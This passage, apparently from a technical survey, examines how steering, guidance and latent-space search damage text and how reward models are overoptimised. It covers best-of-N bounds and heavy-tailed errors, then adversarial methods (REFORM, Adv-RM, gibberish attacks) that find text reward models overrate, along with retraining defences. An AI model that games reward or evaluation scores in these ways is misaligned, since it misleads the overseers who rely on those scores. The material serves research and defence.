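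The measurement also covers only the first 50 tokens, so that answers of different lengths can be compared. In a 1,000-token answer, it leaves out 95% of the text, including any repetition that starts late. A language model judge read the whole answers and gave the best settings 87 to 95 out of 100 for coherence, against 94 or 95 for the well-behaved model without steering. These scores are close partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence. Even so, coherence under uniform compassion steering declined over ten turns of conversation.

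Text also degrades under a different kind of guidance when that guidance is strong. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Classifier-free guidance runs such a model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. If the logits are $\ell^c$ with the prompt and $\ell^u$ without it, the guided logits are $\ell^c + w(\ell^c - \ell^u)$, where $w$ is the guidance weight. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) varied $w$ on tasks with checkable constraints, such as using certain keywords or keeping to a length. They measured fluency on seven of the tasks as perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Each cell below gives the perplexity followed by the share of outputs that met the constraint.

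| Task | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three keywords | 43, 69% | 32, 86% | 45, 84% | 124, 77% |
| Length | 255, 33% | 121, 88% | 257, 81% | 1,364, 57% |
| Sentiment | 84, 59% | 31, 67% | 53, 64% | 132, 58% |
| Several constraints | 75, 60% | 35, 80% | 55, 87% | 130, 79% |

Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5, where it was below its value with no guidance. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum.

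The constraint checker would not have detected the loss of fluency. On the keyword task at weight 4, the text has nearly three times the perplexity of unguided text but meets the constraint more often. With several constraints, success is highest at weights of 1.5 and 2, where perplexity is a third to a half above its minimum, so anyone tuning the weight by success alone would go past the most fluent setting. Zhou and colleagues also found that some of the damage comes from guiding for too long. When they switched guidance off at the point where each prompt no longer needed it, perplexity fell on 11 of the 12 tasks they could test, and success dropped by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. No reward model steered this text, so the results show how strong guidance affects fluency but not how a reward model would score the output.

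### Direction matters as well as size

Two edits of equal length can have very different effects. In Xu and colleagues' formula, $L$ allows for this, since it is large for a direction that runs along the manifold and small for one that cuts across it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured a related property. They started from a loss that is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a first token typical of the intended behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". They then estimated the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector $v$:

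$$H = \nabla_v^2\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p(y \mid x, v)\big]$$

where $y$ is the chosen token and $x$ the prompt. The eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, are the sharp directions, along which the loss curves most steeply. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest one they estimated. The later layers cause most of this, because they amplify some directions far more than others, and by amounts that vary from prompt to prompt.

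A small part of an edit can therefore account for most of the curvature along it. Suppose 3% of the edit's squared length lies in a direction with curvature 100, and the other 97% in a direction with curvature 1. The curvature along the edit is 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 1 = 3.97, and the 3% contributes about three-quarters of it.

In measurements of ordinary steering vectors, the sharp part held 1–5% of the squared length. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the next-token distribution by about 19 nats of KL divergence, a log-probability gap equivalent to a factor of about 180 million. Removing a sharp part with 2.6% of the squared length reduced the divergence to about 5 or 6 nats. Azizi and colleagues attribute essentially all of the divergence to that part, but two-thirds to three-quarters is a safer estimate given what remained.

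KL divergence measures how far the predictions moved, but a large move can still produce sensible text. Steering with the sharp part alone gives better evidence on coherence. In a task meant to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, strong steering of this kind made 70–100% of the outputs incoherent.

This may be a bigger problem for gradient-guided search than for steering. A gradient passed back through the later layers tends to be largest in the directions those layers amplify, so an edit that follows it could put much more than 5% of its squared length into sharp directions. This is a conjecture, since Azizi and colleagues studied fixed steering vectors. If it is right, limiting an edit's length will give less protection than it seems to.

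### How a collapse can escape the usual checks

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared several checks on the same steered models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered each model towards or away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore correctness.

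Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when steering strengthened a persona than when it suppressed one. Perplexity did not reliably reflect this difference. It roughly tracked the collapse on Llama, but on Qwen it rose by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence collapsed much faster in one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where free text had become incoherent, presumably because a multiple-choice answer is too short for a collapse to develop. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, declined modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths.

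In one of Izawa and colleagues' samples from Qwen, the humorous persona explains how to recycle household items. Without steering, the answer is a set of jokes about bottles and batteries, and it scores 78 for coherence. The score falls to 46 at steering strength 1, 11 at 1.5, and 0.3 at 2.5, where most of the answer is the word "like" repeated.

Repetition of this kind can lower perplexity. After "like, like, like", a language model gives a high probability to another "like". Suppose a 100-token answer opens with 20 strange tokens at 5 nats of surprisal each and then repeats itself for 80 tokens at 0.1 nats each. It averages 1.08 nats per token, a perplexity of 2.9. Sensible prose that averages 2 nats has a perplexity of 7.4, so the broken answer looks more fluent. This may well contribute to the mismatch on Qwen, though Izawa and colleagues do not give it as the reason.

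The judge's coherence ratings are probably sound for a severe collapse but less certain for a mild one. Three people agreed with them in 92% of comparisons, but these were easy cases, each pairing an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. The low-scoring answers also tended to contain more capital letters and fewer line breaks, which may have partly influenced the ratings.

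### Garbled working can lead to a correct answer

In LatentSeek's examples, some garbled solutions to mathematics problems still reach the correct answer. The policy has the original problem in its context when it continues from the edited opening, so a doubled word or stray fragment may not stop it from solving the problem. Damage to a number or an equation would be harder to overcome. The examples don't show how often the policy recovers, because garbled solutions with wrong answers would illustrate the method poorly and may have been left out.

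A reward model that learned mostly from readable answers can make errors in both directions. It may give a low score to a correct answer with a garbled opening, so the search discards a good candidate, or a high score to a smooth answer that is wrong. An exact check of the final result avoids both errors, but it needs a known answer and doesn't measure whether a reader could follow the working.

It helps to separate three properties of a text. Local fluency means that each short stretch reads like normal language. Coherence across sentences means that the sentences agree with one another and address the question. Correctness means that the answer is right. Suppose the question is: "A house has three floors with four windows on each, and two of the windows are boarded up. How many are not?" A guided policy might reply:

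> Each of the three floors has four windows, so the house has twelve windows in total. Since two of the nine windows are open at night, we add them to the number of floors. The house therefore has five windows that are not boarded up.

Every sentence is grammatical, and the phrases are typical of worked solutions. But twelve windows become nine without explanation, and adding windows to floors is irrelevant to the question, whose correct answer is ten.

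Perplexity would barely reveal these faults, because it averages over all the tokens and the faults affect only a few. Suppose the reply has 60 tokens. Three of them, around "nine" and "number of floors", have a surprisal of 6 nats, and the other 57 have 1.5. The perplexity is then 5.6, compared with 4.5 if all 60 tokens had 1.5 nats. Ordinary answers to the same question could easily differ by that much.

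A coherence judge should detect the jump from twelve to nine. It would find fewer faults if the second sentence said "Two more windows are boarded up, and twelve plus two is fourteen" and the third gave fourteen as the answer. That reply is fluent and fairly coherent, and a judge instructed to ignore correctness, like the one Izawa and colleagues used, could give it a high score.

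## Why can a score that works on ordinary samples fail on searched text?

A reward model can be accurate on the policy's ordinary answers and still mislead a latent-space search, for two reasons. The search proposes text from a different distribution, on which the score may have larger errors. It also favours high scores, which an answer can get either by being good or by being overrated. Best-of-N has only the second problem, and the harm has a simple upper bound.

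### How selection and unfamiliar text combine

Selection inflates scores even when every candidate is an ordinary sample. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both have a normal distribution with variance 1. Best-of-64 then returns an answer that scores about 3.3 points above average, and only half of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For an answer with score $s$, true quality $q$ and error $e$,

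$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If searched text has an error variance of 4 instead of 1, the same 3.3 points contain only 0.7 points of quality.

Under this rule a higher score still means a better answer on average. Things go worse when overrated text sits at the very top of the score range. Suppose one ordinary sample in a thousand is nonsense with a quality of 0, and the reward model scores it above everything else. The score ranks all other answers perfectly, and their quality runs evenly from 0 to 1. The average quality of the best-of-N answer is then

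$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.999)^{N},$$

which is 0.50 for a single sample, 0.94 at N = 31 and 0.37 at N = 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "hacking threshold" for the N at which quality stops rising, here 31.

Suppose a search turns a tenth of the candidates into nonsense of this kind. The threshold drops to 3. Because nonsense is now common and we select the candidate with the highest score, the one selected from 64 searched candidates is nonsense 99.9% of the time.

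### Best-of-N magnifies errors at most N-fold

Because best-of-N returns only what it drew, the probability $\pi_N$ that it returns an answer $y$ is at most N times the policy's own:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \le N\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-$N$ returns an answer $y$ when no two answers have the same score. It is $F^N - (F^-)^N$, where $F$ is the chance that an ordinary sample scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Since $F - F^- = \pi(y \mid x)$, the probability has the same cap of $N\pi(y \mid x)$.

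The cap carries over to averages. Let $o(y)$ be the amount by which the score overrates an answer, or zero if it doesn't. Multiplying both sides by $o(y)$ and summing over all answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[o] \le N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[o].$$

If 1 ordinary sample in 100,000 is nonsense that the reward model overrates, best-of-64 returns such text at most 0.064% of the time, even if the model scores it above every good answer. This limit rises with the number of samples, and at 100,000 samples the rate can reach 63%.

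Latent-space search has no such factor. The number of search steps can't be used as N, because one large step can change every edited token. The edit to the house prompt raised the probability of "purple" from 0.07% to 67%, making that single word about 1,000 times as likely. If a search makes each of 30 tokens only 2.7 times as likely, the whole text becomes about 10 trillion times as likely. A search could therefore return the 1-in-100,000 nonsense every time. The problem is narrower when a method edits only the opening and the policy samples the rest, because the whole factor then comes from the opening.

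Ordinary testing would probably miss this failure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure a reward model by how often it misorders two typical answers drawn from the policy. The nonsense in this example appears in at most 1 such pair in 50,000, so a reward model that always ranked it first could still have an error rate near zero.

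### What accuracy on ordinary samples can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express the same idea through coverage, which measures how well the policy's samples represent the answers of some other policy $\nu$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \nu}\left[\frac{\nu(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. If $\nu$ always produces the same answer, and the policy produces it once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is 1,000. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on answers from $\nu$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. When $\nu$ is best-of-N, the N-fold cap limits $C$ to at most N, so the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

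Huang and colleagues use this to bound how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy with coverage $C$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term falls as N grows because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second rises because more draws bring in more overrated text. For $C$ = 10 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the sum is 1.03 at N = 10, 0.20 at 100, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.00 at 10,000. The paper also constructs cases in which best-of-N loses quality at about the rate of the second term. In its experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose with N and then fell.

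For a latent-space search, the error bound depends on the coverage of the search's own output instead of on N. If the search always returns one text whose probability is $10^{-13}$, the bound is about 30,000 on a scale that ends at 1, so it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that a better selection rule cannot avoid this problem in general. For any method and any coverage level $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a reward model and a true reward for which the loss is at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Gradients presumably don't help, since they come from the same reward model and add no information about quality.

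### How far has the search moved?

Researchers often compare methods by KL divergence from the policy. For best-of-N the calculation is short. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary answers that score no higher than the returned one. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

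This is 3.2 nats for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, close to exact when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, as is usually the case with long answers. If a policy has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is.

Suppose a search shifts the policy by 1 nat per token over 30 tokens, for a total of 30 nats. Best-of-N would need an N of about 3 × 10¹³ to shift it as far, which would take around 900 years at a thousand samples a second. The largest N that Gao and colleagues tested was 60,000, a shift of about 10 nats.

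Equal KL doesn't mean equal risk, though. The "purple" edit has a KL of 4.2 nats, the same as best-of-186, but it produces "purple" in that position 67% of the time, while best-of-186 can do so at most 12% of the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a case where the larger move is safer. Three answers are equally likely and equally good, but the reward model overrates the second by 1 point. Moving 0.28 nats towards the first answer cuts the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving 0.013 nats towards the second raises it to 0.40.

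The comparison is especially misleading for a deterministic search, which always returns the same text for a given prompt. Its KL divergence is simply the surprisal of that text. An unremarkable 40-token answer can have a surprisal of 28 nats, which would correspond to an N of about 4 × 10¹². The same figure would apply to a method that ignored the reward model and always returned that answer. Splitting the divergence into two parts shows what has gone wrong:

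$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi) = \big(\mathbb{E}_\nu[S] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[S]\big) + \big(H(\pi) - H(\nu)\big)$$

$S$ is surprisal under the policy, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. The first bracket is the excess surprisal of searched answers over ordinary ones. The second bracket is the loss of variety, which doesn't make any single answer strange. If ordinary answers average 0.7 nats per token and the search always returns one 30-token answer averaging 1 nat per token, only 9 of the 30 nats are excess surprisal.

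Excess surprisal is therefore a fairer measure of how unusual the text is, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the search selected for high scores. A search could pick the most overrated of a trillion ordinary-looking answers, and that answer could have no excess surprisal.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation are those of Gao and colleagues from 2022. They let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and recorded the gold score. As selection grew stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain from best-of-N followed

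$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers leaving the reward model's training distribution, and larger reward models did have a smaller $\beta$. But they did not test that explanation separately, and the nonsense example above produces a similar peak with ordinary samples alone. The curve also depends on the method. Under reinforcement learning, the gain followed $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and the policy moved much further in KL before the gain peaked, so there is no reason to expect the best-of-N curve to fit latent-space search.

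More recent work relates the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons and N up to 8,192. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold reward well, though $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy.

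In a simplified model where each answer's quality is independent, 300,000 comparisons support at most about 13 nats of useful movement, and 30 nats would take roughly 5 × 10¹² comparisons. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a real reward model, because a neural network can generalise from a comparison to similar answers outside the dataset, which the simplified model rules out.

The score alone cannot show when further search has started to make the text worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for training with a pass-or-fail verifier. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the training record is the same as it would be if those answers were right. The same logic applies to the record of a search. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%. Accepted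 correct answers then fall from 45% to 42% of the total, but the verifier's record shows only the rise in acceptance.

The best-of-N baselines that Yuan and colleagues ran on harmful requests are a mild example. With a small base model, going from 32 to 64 samples raised the average reward from −8.07 to −7.16, but the share of harmful replies stayed at about 44%.

### When rare errors are very large

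The damage from selection also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

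A policy can raise its average score by very occasionally producing hugely overrated answers. For example, returning answers overrated by 1,000 points once in 1,000 times raises the average by 1 point. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, such answers already occur once in a million samples, and making them a thousand times more common requires a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats from the original policy. Using answers overrated by a million points to get the same gain requires even less. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, both cases require about 1 nat. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit. They note that independence probably fails in practice.

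Errors matter most when they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) reports a simulation with a safe and an unsafe class of answers. When the unsafe class no longer had the heavier error tail, best-of-N stopped choosing unsafe answers by N = 32. Similarly, if a pool mixed searched and ordinary answers and errors were more extreme on the searched ones, the top-scoring answer in a large enough pool would nearly always be a searched one, whether or not it was better.

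The available measurements mostly suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama-7B-chat with the reward model Starling-7B-alpha and found an approximately normal distribution. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found an upper tail close to normal in 5,000 samples from each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem. Both studies measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and neither sample provides much information about text that occurs less often than about once in several thousand samples.

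Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search over tokens for text that Starling would score highly. This search edits tokens directly, so it is related to latent-space search but different from it. Its best 133-token text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the policy's own samples. The text's surprisal was about 1,340 nats, or 10 per token, which is roughly what a model would give if it considered all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely. The text is almost certainly gibberish, despite its high score.

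Kwa and colleagues find this reassuring because producing the gibberish even 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Their reasoning applies only to methods that penalize improbable text. SEA's objective would reject the gibberish, since at $\alpha$ = 10 a gain of 1.9 points offsets only 19 nats of improbability. A search without such a penalty could return it every time.

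### Why the search might still be worth trusting

None of this shows that a searched answer's score is wrong. Huang and colleagues' lower bound holds for the worst combination of reward model and true reward, in which the model's errors occur where they do the most harm. What a real reward model learned from ordinary text may well also apply to searched text.

Staying close to the policy isn't always safer either. In another of Wahi's examples, a worthless answer makes up half of the ordinary samples and has the highest score. Best-of-N then lowers true quality from 0.31 towards zero. A search that moved away from that answer would do better.

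The strongest reason for optimism is that a good score can quickly lead a search to answers that sampling would almost never find. Yuan and colleagues recorded how many samples best-of-N needed to produce a safe reply to each harmful request, and the number rose as safe replies became less probable. Guided search can avoid much of this sampling. Suppose a good answer depends on ten choices, each with ten equally likely options, only one of them right. Ordinary sampling gets all ten right once in 10 billion attempts on average. A search that settles one choice at a time, using a score that always ranks the right option highest, needs about 100 evaluations.

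The score doesn't have to be perfect for the search to work, but it has to be accurate along the search path, including on half-corrected answers that the policy would rarely write. If the score is right about each choice 90% of the time, the search gets all ten right in 35% of attempts. At 50%, it gets all ten right in only 0.1% of attempts, which is still 10 million times better than sampling, but the other 99.9% of the answers it returns contain at least one wrong choice that scored higher than the right one.

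## How easily are reward models fooled by unusual text, and does retraining help?

A search can exploit a reward model only if it can reach text that the model scores too highly. Researchers have found such text for some of the best public reward models, and several have tried to fix the models. They made their test answers by rewriting existing ones, using guided decoding, or training a policy to produce them. None of them edited a policy's hidden states, so their results are only indirect evidence about latent-space search.

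### Rewording can reverse a ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the items in RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score. Its 28 transformations preserve the meaning, or at least the correct ranking. Some add ten quotation marks on each side of the text, some paraphrase it or introduce typing errors, and others apply only to code, mathematics or safety. Accuracy fell substantially for reward models of every type and size tested, often to below the 50% expected from guessing. The reward model that did best on the original items was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 transformations.

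One cause is that reward models can rely on formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solution always has its result in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. A drop that large means the ranking depended on the format for at least a fifth of the items.

These tests hold true quality nearly constant, which a fair comparison between searched and ordinary text requires. Typing errors make an answer worse, but they affect both answers in a pair, so the better one should still score higher. Some transformations hardly changed the rankings but changed the scores a lot. Such a shift would matter if the highest-scoring answer were chosen from a mix of searched and ordinary ones.

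As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. With $s$ as the human rating, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the weight of the agreement between the two scores. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Items | Original: standard | Original: with paraphrases | Altered: standard | Altered: with paraphrases |
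|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On chat, altering the text lowered the old model's accuracy by 15.3 points and the new model's by 7.9. Only 4.3 points of that 7.4-point difference come from higher accuracy on the altered items, and the other 3.1 come from lower accuracy on the original ones. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered items.

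Training on paraphrases also helped against quite different changes to the text. One of these changes quotes the better answer before the question and tells the reader to ignore it. This cut the standard model's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%, while the model trained on paraphrases reached 65.8%. When both models chose among 64 ordinary samples, language model judges preferred the choices of the model trained on paraphrases in up to 59% of comparisons.

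### Fluent answers that the score misjudges

Rewriting text by fixed rules finds only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead use the reward model to guide the search for its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, looks for bad answers with high scores and good answers with low ones.

To find overrated answers, they start with a policy $\pi^-$ trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write what people rejected. At each position it proposes its $k$ most probable tokens, and the search picks the token $v$ that maximises

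$$r(x, y_{<i}v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

The first term raises the score and the second keeps the text fluent. To find underrated answers, the search starts from a policy that writes the kind of answers people preferred, then picks tokens that lower the score. In both cases the reward model has to score unfinished answers, which Pathmanathan and Huang accept as an imperfect shortcut.

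Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that each result was still the good or bad answer it was meant to be. REFORM was better than random changes or prompted rewriting at finding underrated good answers, but these simpler methods worked about as well for finding overrated bad answers.

To repair the reward model, REFORM starts with the 5% of training pairs that have the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, which are the pairs the model already ranks most confidently. It creates a variant of each answer in these pairs, keeps the variants that the model misranks, and adds them to the training data with the correct ranking. One dataset grew by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, because each selected pair can supply two new ones.

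The workshop version by Pathmanathan and Huang reports an average improvement in robustness of 35–45%, but gives this figure only in the abstract and does not define it. The experiments measure how much the reward model's win rate (its accuracy on preference pairs) drops when text is altered by padding, capital letters in harmful words, repetition or misspelling. The most natural reading is that REFORM makes this drop 35–45% smaller. For example, if padding had lowered accuracy from 65% to 45%, a 40% improvement would shrink the drop from 20 points to 12 and leave accuracy at 53%. The results appear only as bar charts without printed values, so readers cannot check the average.

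REFORM did slightly worse than the original on capital letters. On unaltered pairs, its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, differences that a test of 512 pairs can barely detect. These reward models were weak by that measure, and a repair that works on them may help a strong one less. Still, training on the examples REFORM found helped against changes made by a different process, which is a good sign. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness, because a search through text can't find every possible failure.

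### Training a policy to write overrated answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, went further and trained a policy to produce bad answers that score well. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model $r_1$ and a second reward model $r_2$. Whenever the target scores an answer above the average ordinary answer to the same prompt, the policy receives

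$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

as its training reward, with both scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the target's score is too low, the policy receives a much smaller reward. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so a drop of one standard deviation in the second score is worth as much as a rise of about ten in the first. Once an answer clears the threshold, then, the policy gains mainly by making it look worse to the second model.

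An attack can succeed under either of two criteria. Under the standard criterion, the target scores the attack above another answer to the same prompt, but the judge prefers the other answer. Under the strict criterion, the target scores the attack above the average ordinary answer, but a gold reward model places it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. The paper describes this cutoff as the bottom 5% of ordinary answers, though for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.

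In a test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter targets, Adv-RM met the strict criterion on all 128 held-out prompts. A later test attacked three leading reward models. The table gives the standard success rates, and its final column covers a policy trained only to raise the target's score, for three times the training time that gave the best results.

| Target | Weakness found | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Raising the score only, human judges |
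|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from about 50 answers per method, so they are uncertain by several points. For the 70B model, Llama 405B confirmed far fewer failures than people did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models used as judges can be fooled by the same text. If so, a second language model would be a poor check on this kind of answer.

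The last column is the most relevant to latent-space search, which also tries to raise a score and has no second model to identify bad text. Raising the score alone produced far fewer failures. In the gold-model test, it met the strict criterion on only 1.3% of held-out prompts, and the answers were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. The experiment has no comparison with untrained samples, so the 18–24% failure rate found by human judges may be little more than ordinary disagreement between people and reward models.

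Adv-RM also sets a low threshold for the target's score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the response selected by best-of-64 typically scores about 2.3 standard deviations above average, so an attack that scores just above average would almost never be selected.

### What adversarial retraining repairs

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average, labeled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

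Policies trained with the new reward models also kept improving in quality for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a standard one, though the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. All the retrained reward models had 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the same retraining would repair the three large targets.

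Humans don't check the new labels. Human judgements of the 340B attacks suggest that a fifth of the attacks could be no worse than the ordinary answers, in which case about 200 of the 1,000 new pairs would have doubtful labels. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

The attack's failure after two rounds of retraining is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Adv-RM searches for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any answer that both overrate. A different search might also find weaknesses that this one missed. Adversarial retraining is therefore a good way to fix known weaknesses, but it gives little assurance that no others remain.

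Gaps found in one reward model may not exist in another. The attacks transferred weakly at best between the three large models. This is partly because of the design, since the 70B model was the second scorer in the attacks on the other two, and success depended partly on the text scoring badly on it. But *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) also found that ten reward models ranked one-token answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" very differently, even when the same developer had made them. Training examples that repair one reward model may therefore do little for another. Because reward models differ in this way, disagreement between them may be a warning sign.

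### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Most of the answers discussed so far are readable, but meaningless text can also score well. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce such text, using no information about the reward model except its scores. One target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots by Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), cites this attack.

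GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts scored 17.5 on average, while the gibberish from two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8. The two versions outscored GPT-5's answer 97.6% and 100% of the time. Against a related reward model built on Qwen, they succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time. A person would reject these texts at a glance because they consist of repeated fragments of code and several languages.

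Random gibberish, by contrast, averaged −3.4 on the first reward model, and none of it beat a GPT-5 answer. On the Qwen model, 1% of it did. Both models therefore score most nonsense low, and the nonsense they overrate is so rare that a test on random off-distribution text would have found almost none of it.

The high score can also depend on length, so a reward model can score the opening of a text sensibly but fail badly on the whole. In one version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, but adding the last 256 tokens raised the score above 30.

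Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on such text but did not test any defence. It is unknown whether training on examples from Adv-RM or REFORM would protect against it, but this seems doubtful because REFORM's examples are fluent by design and Adv-RM's mostly contain recognisable language.

### A penalty that needs no adversarial examples

Hong and colleagues look for a cause inside the reward model. Its last step multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a weight vector $w$, so the score is

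$$r(x,y) = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h(x,y) \rVert \cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. These are the reward model's own hidden states, not the ones a search edits in the policy. The length of $w$ stayed close to 1 during training. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore has to widen score gaps by moving the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers apart, and their lengths become more spread out. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread is the main source of overoptimisation.

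Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch. For a batch of $B$ pairs it is

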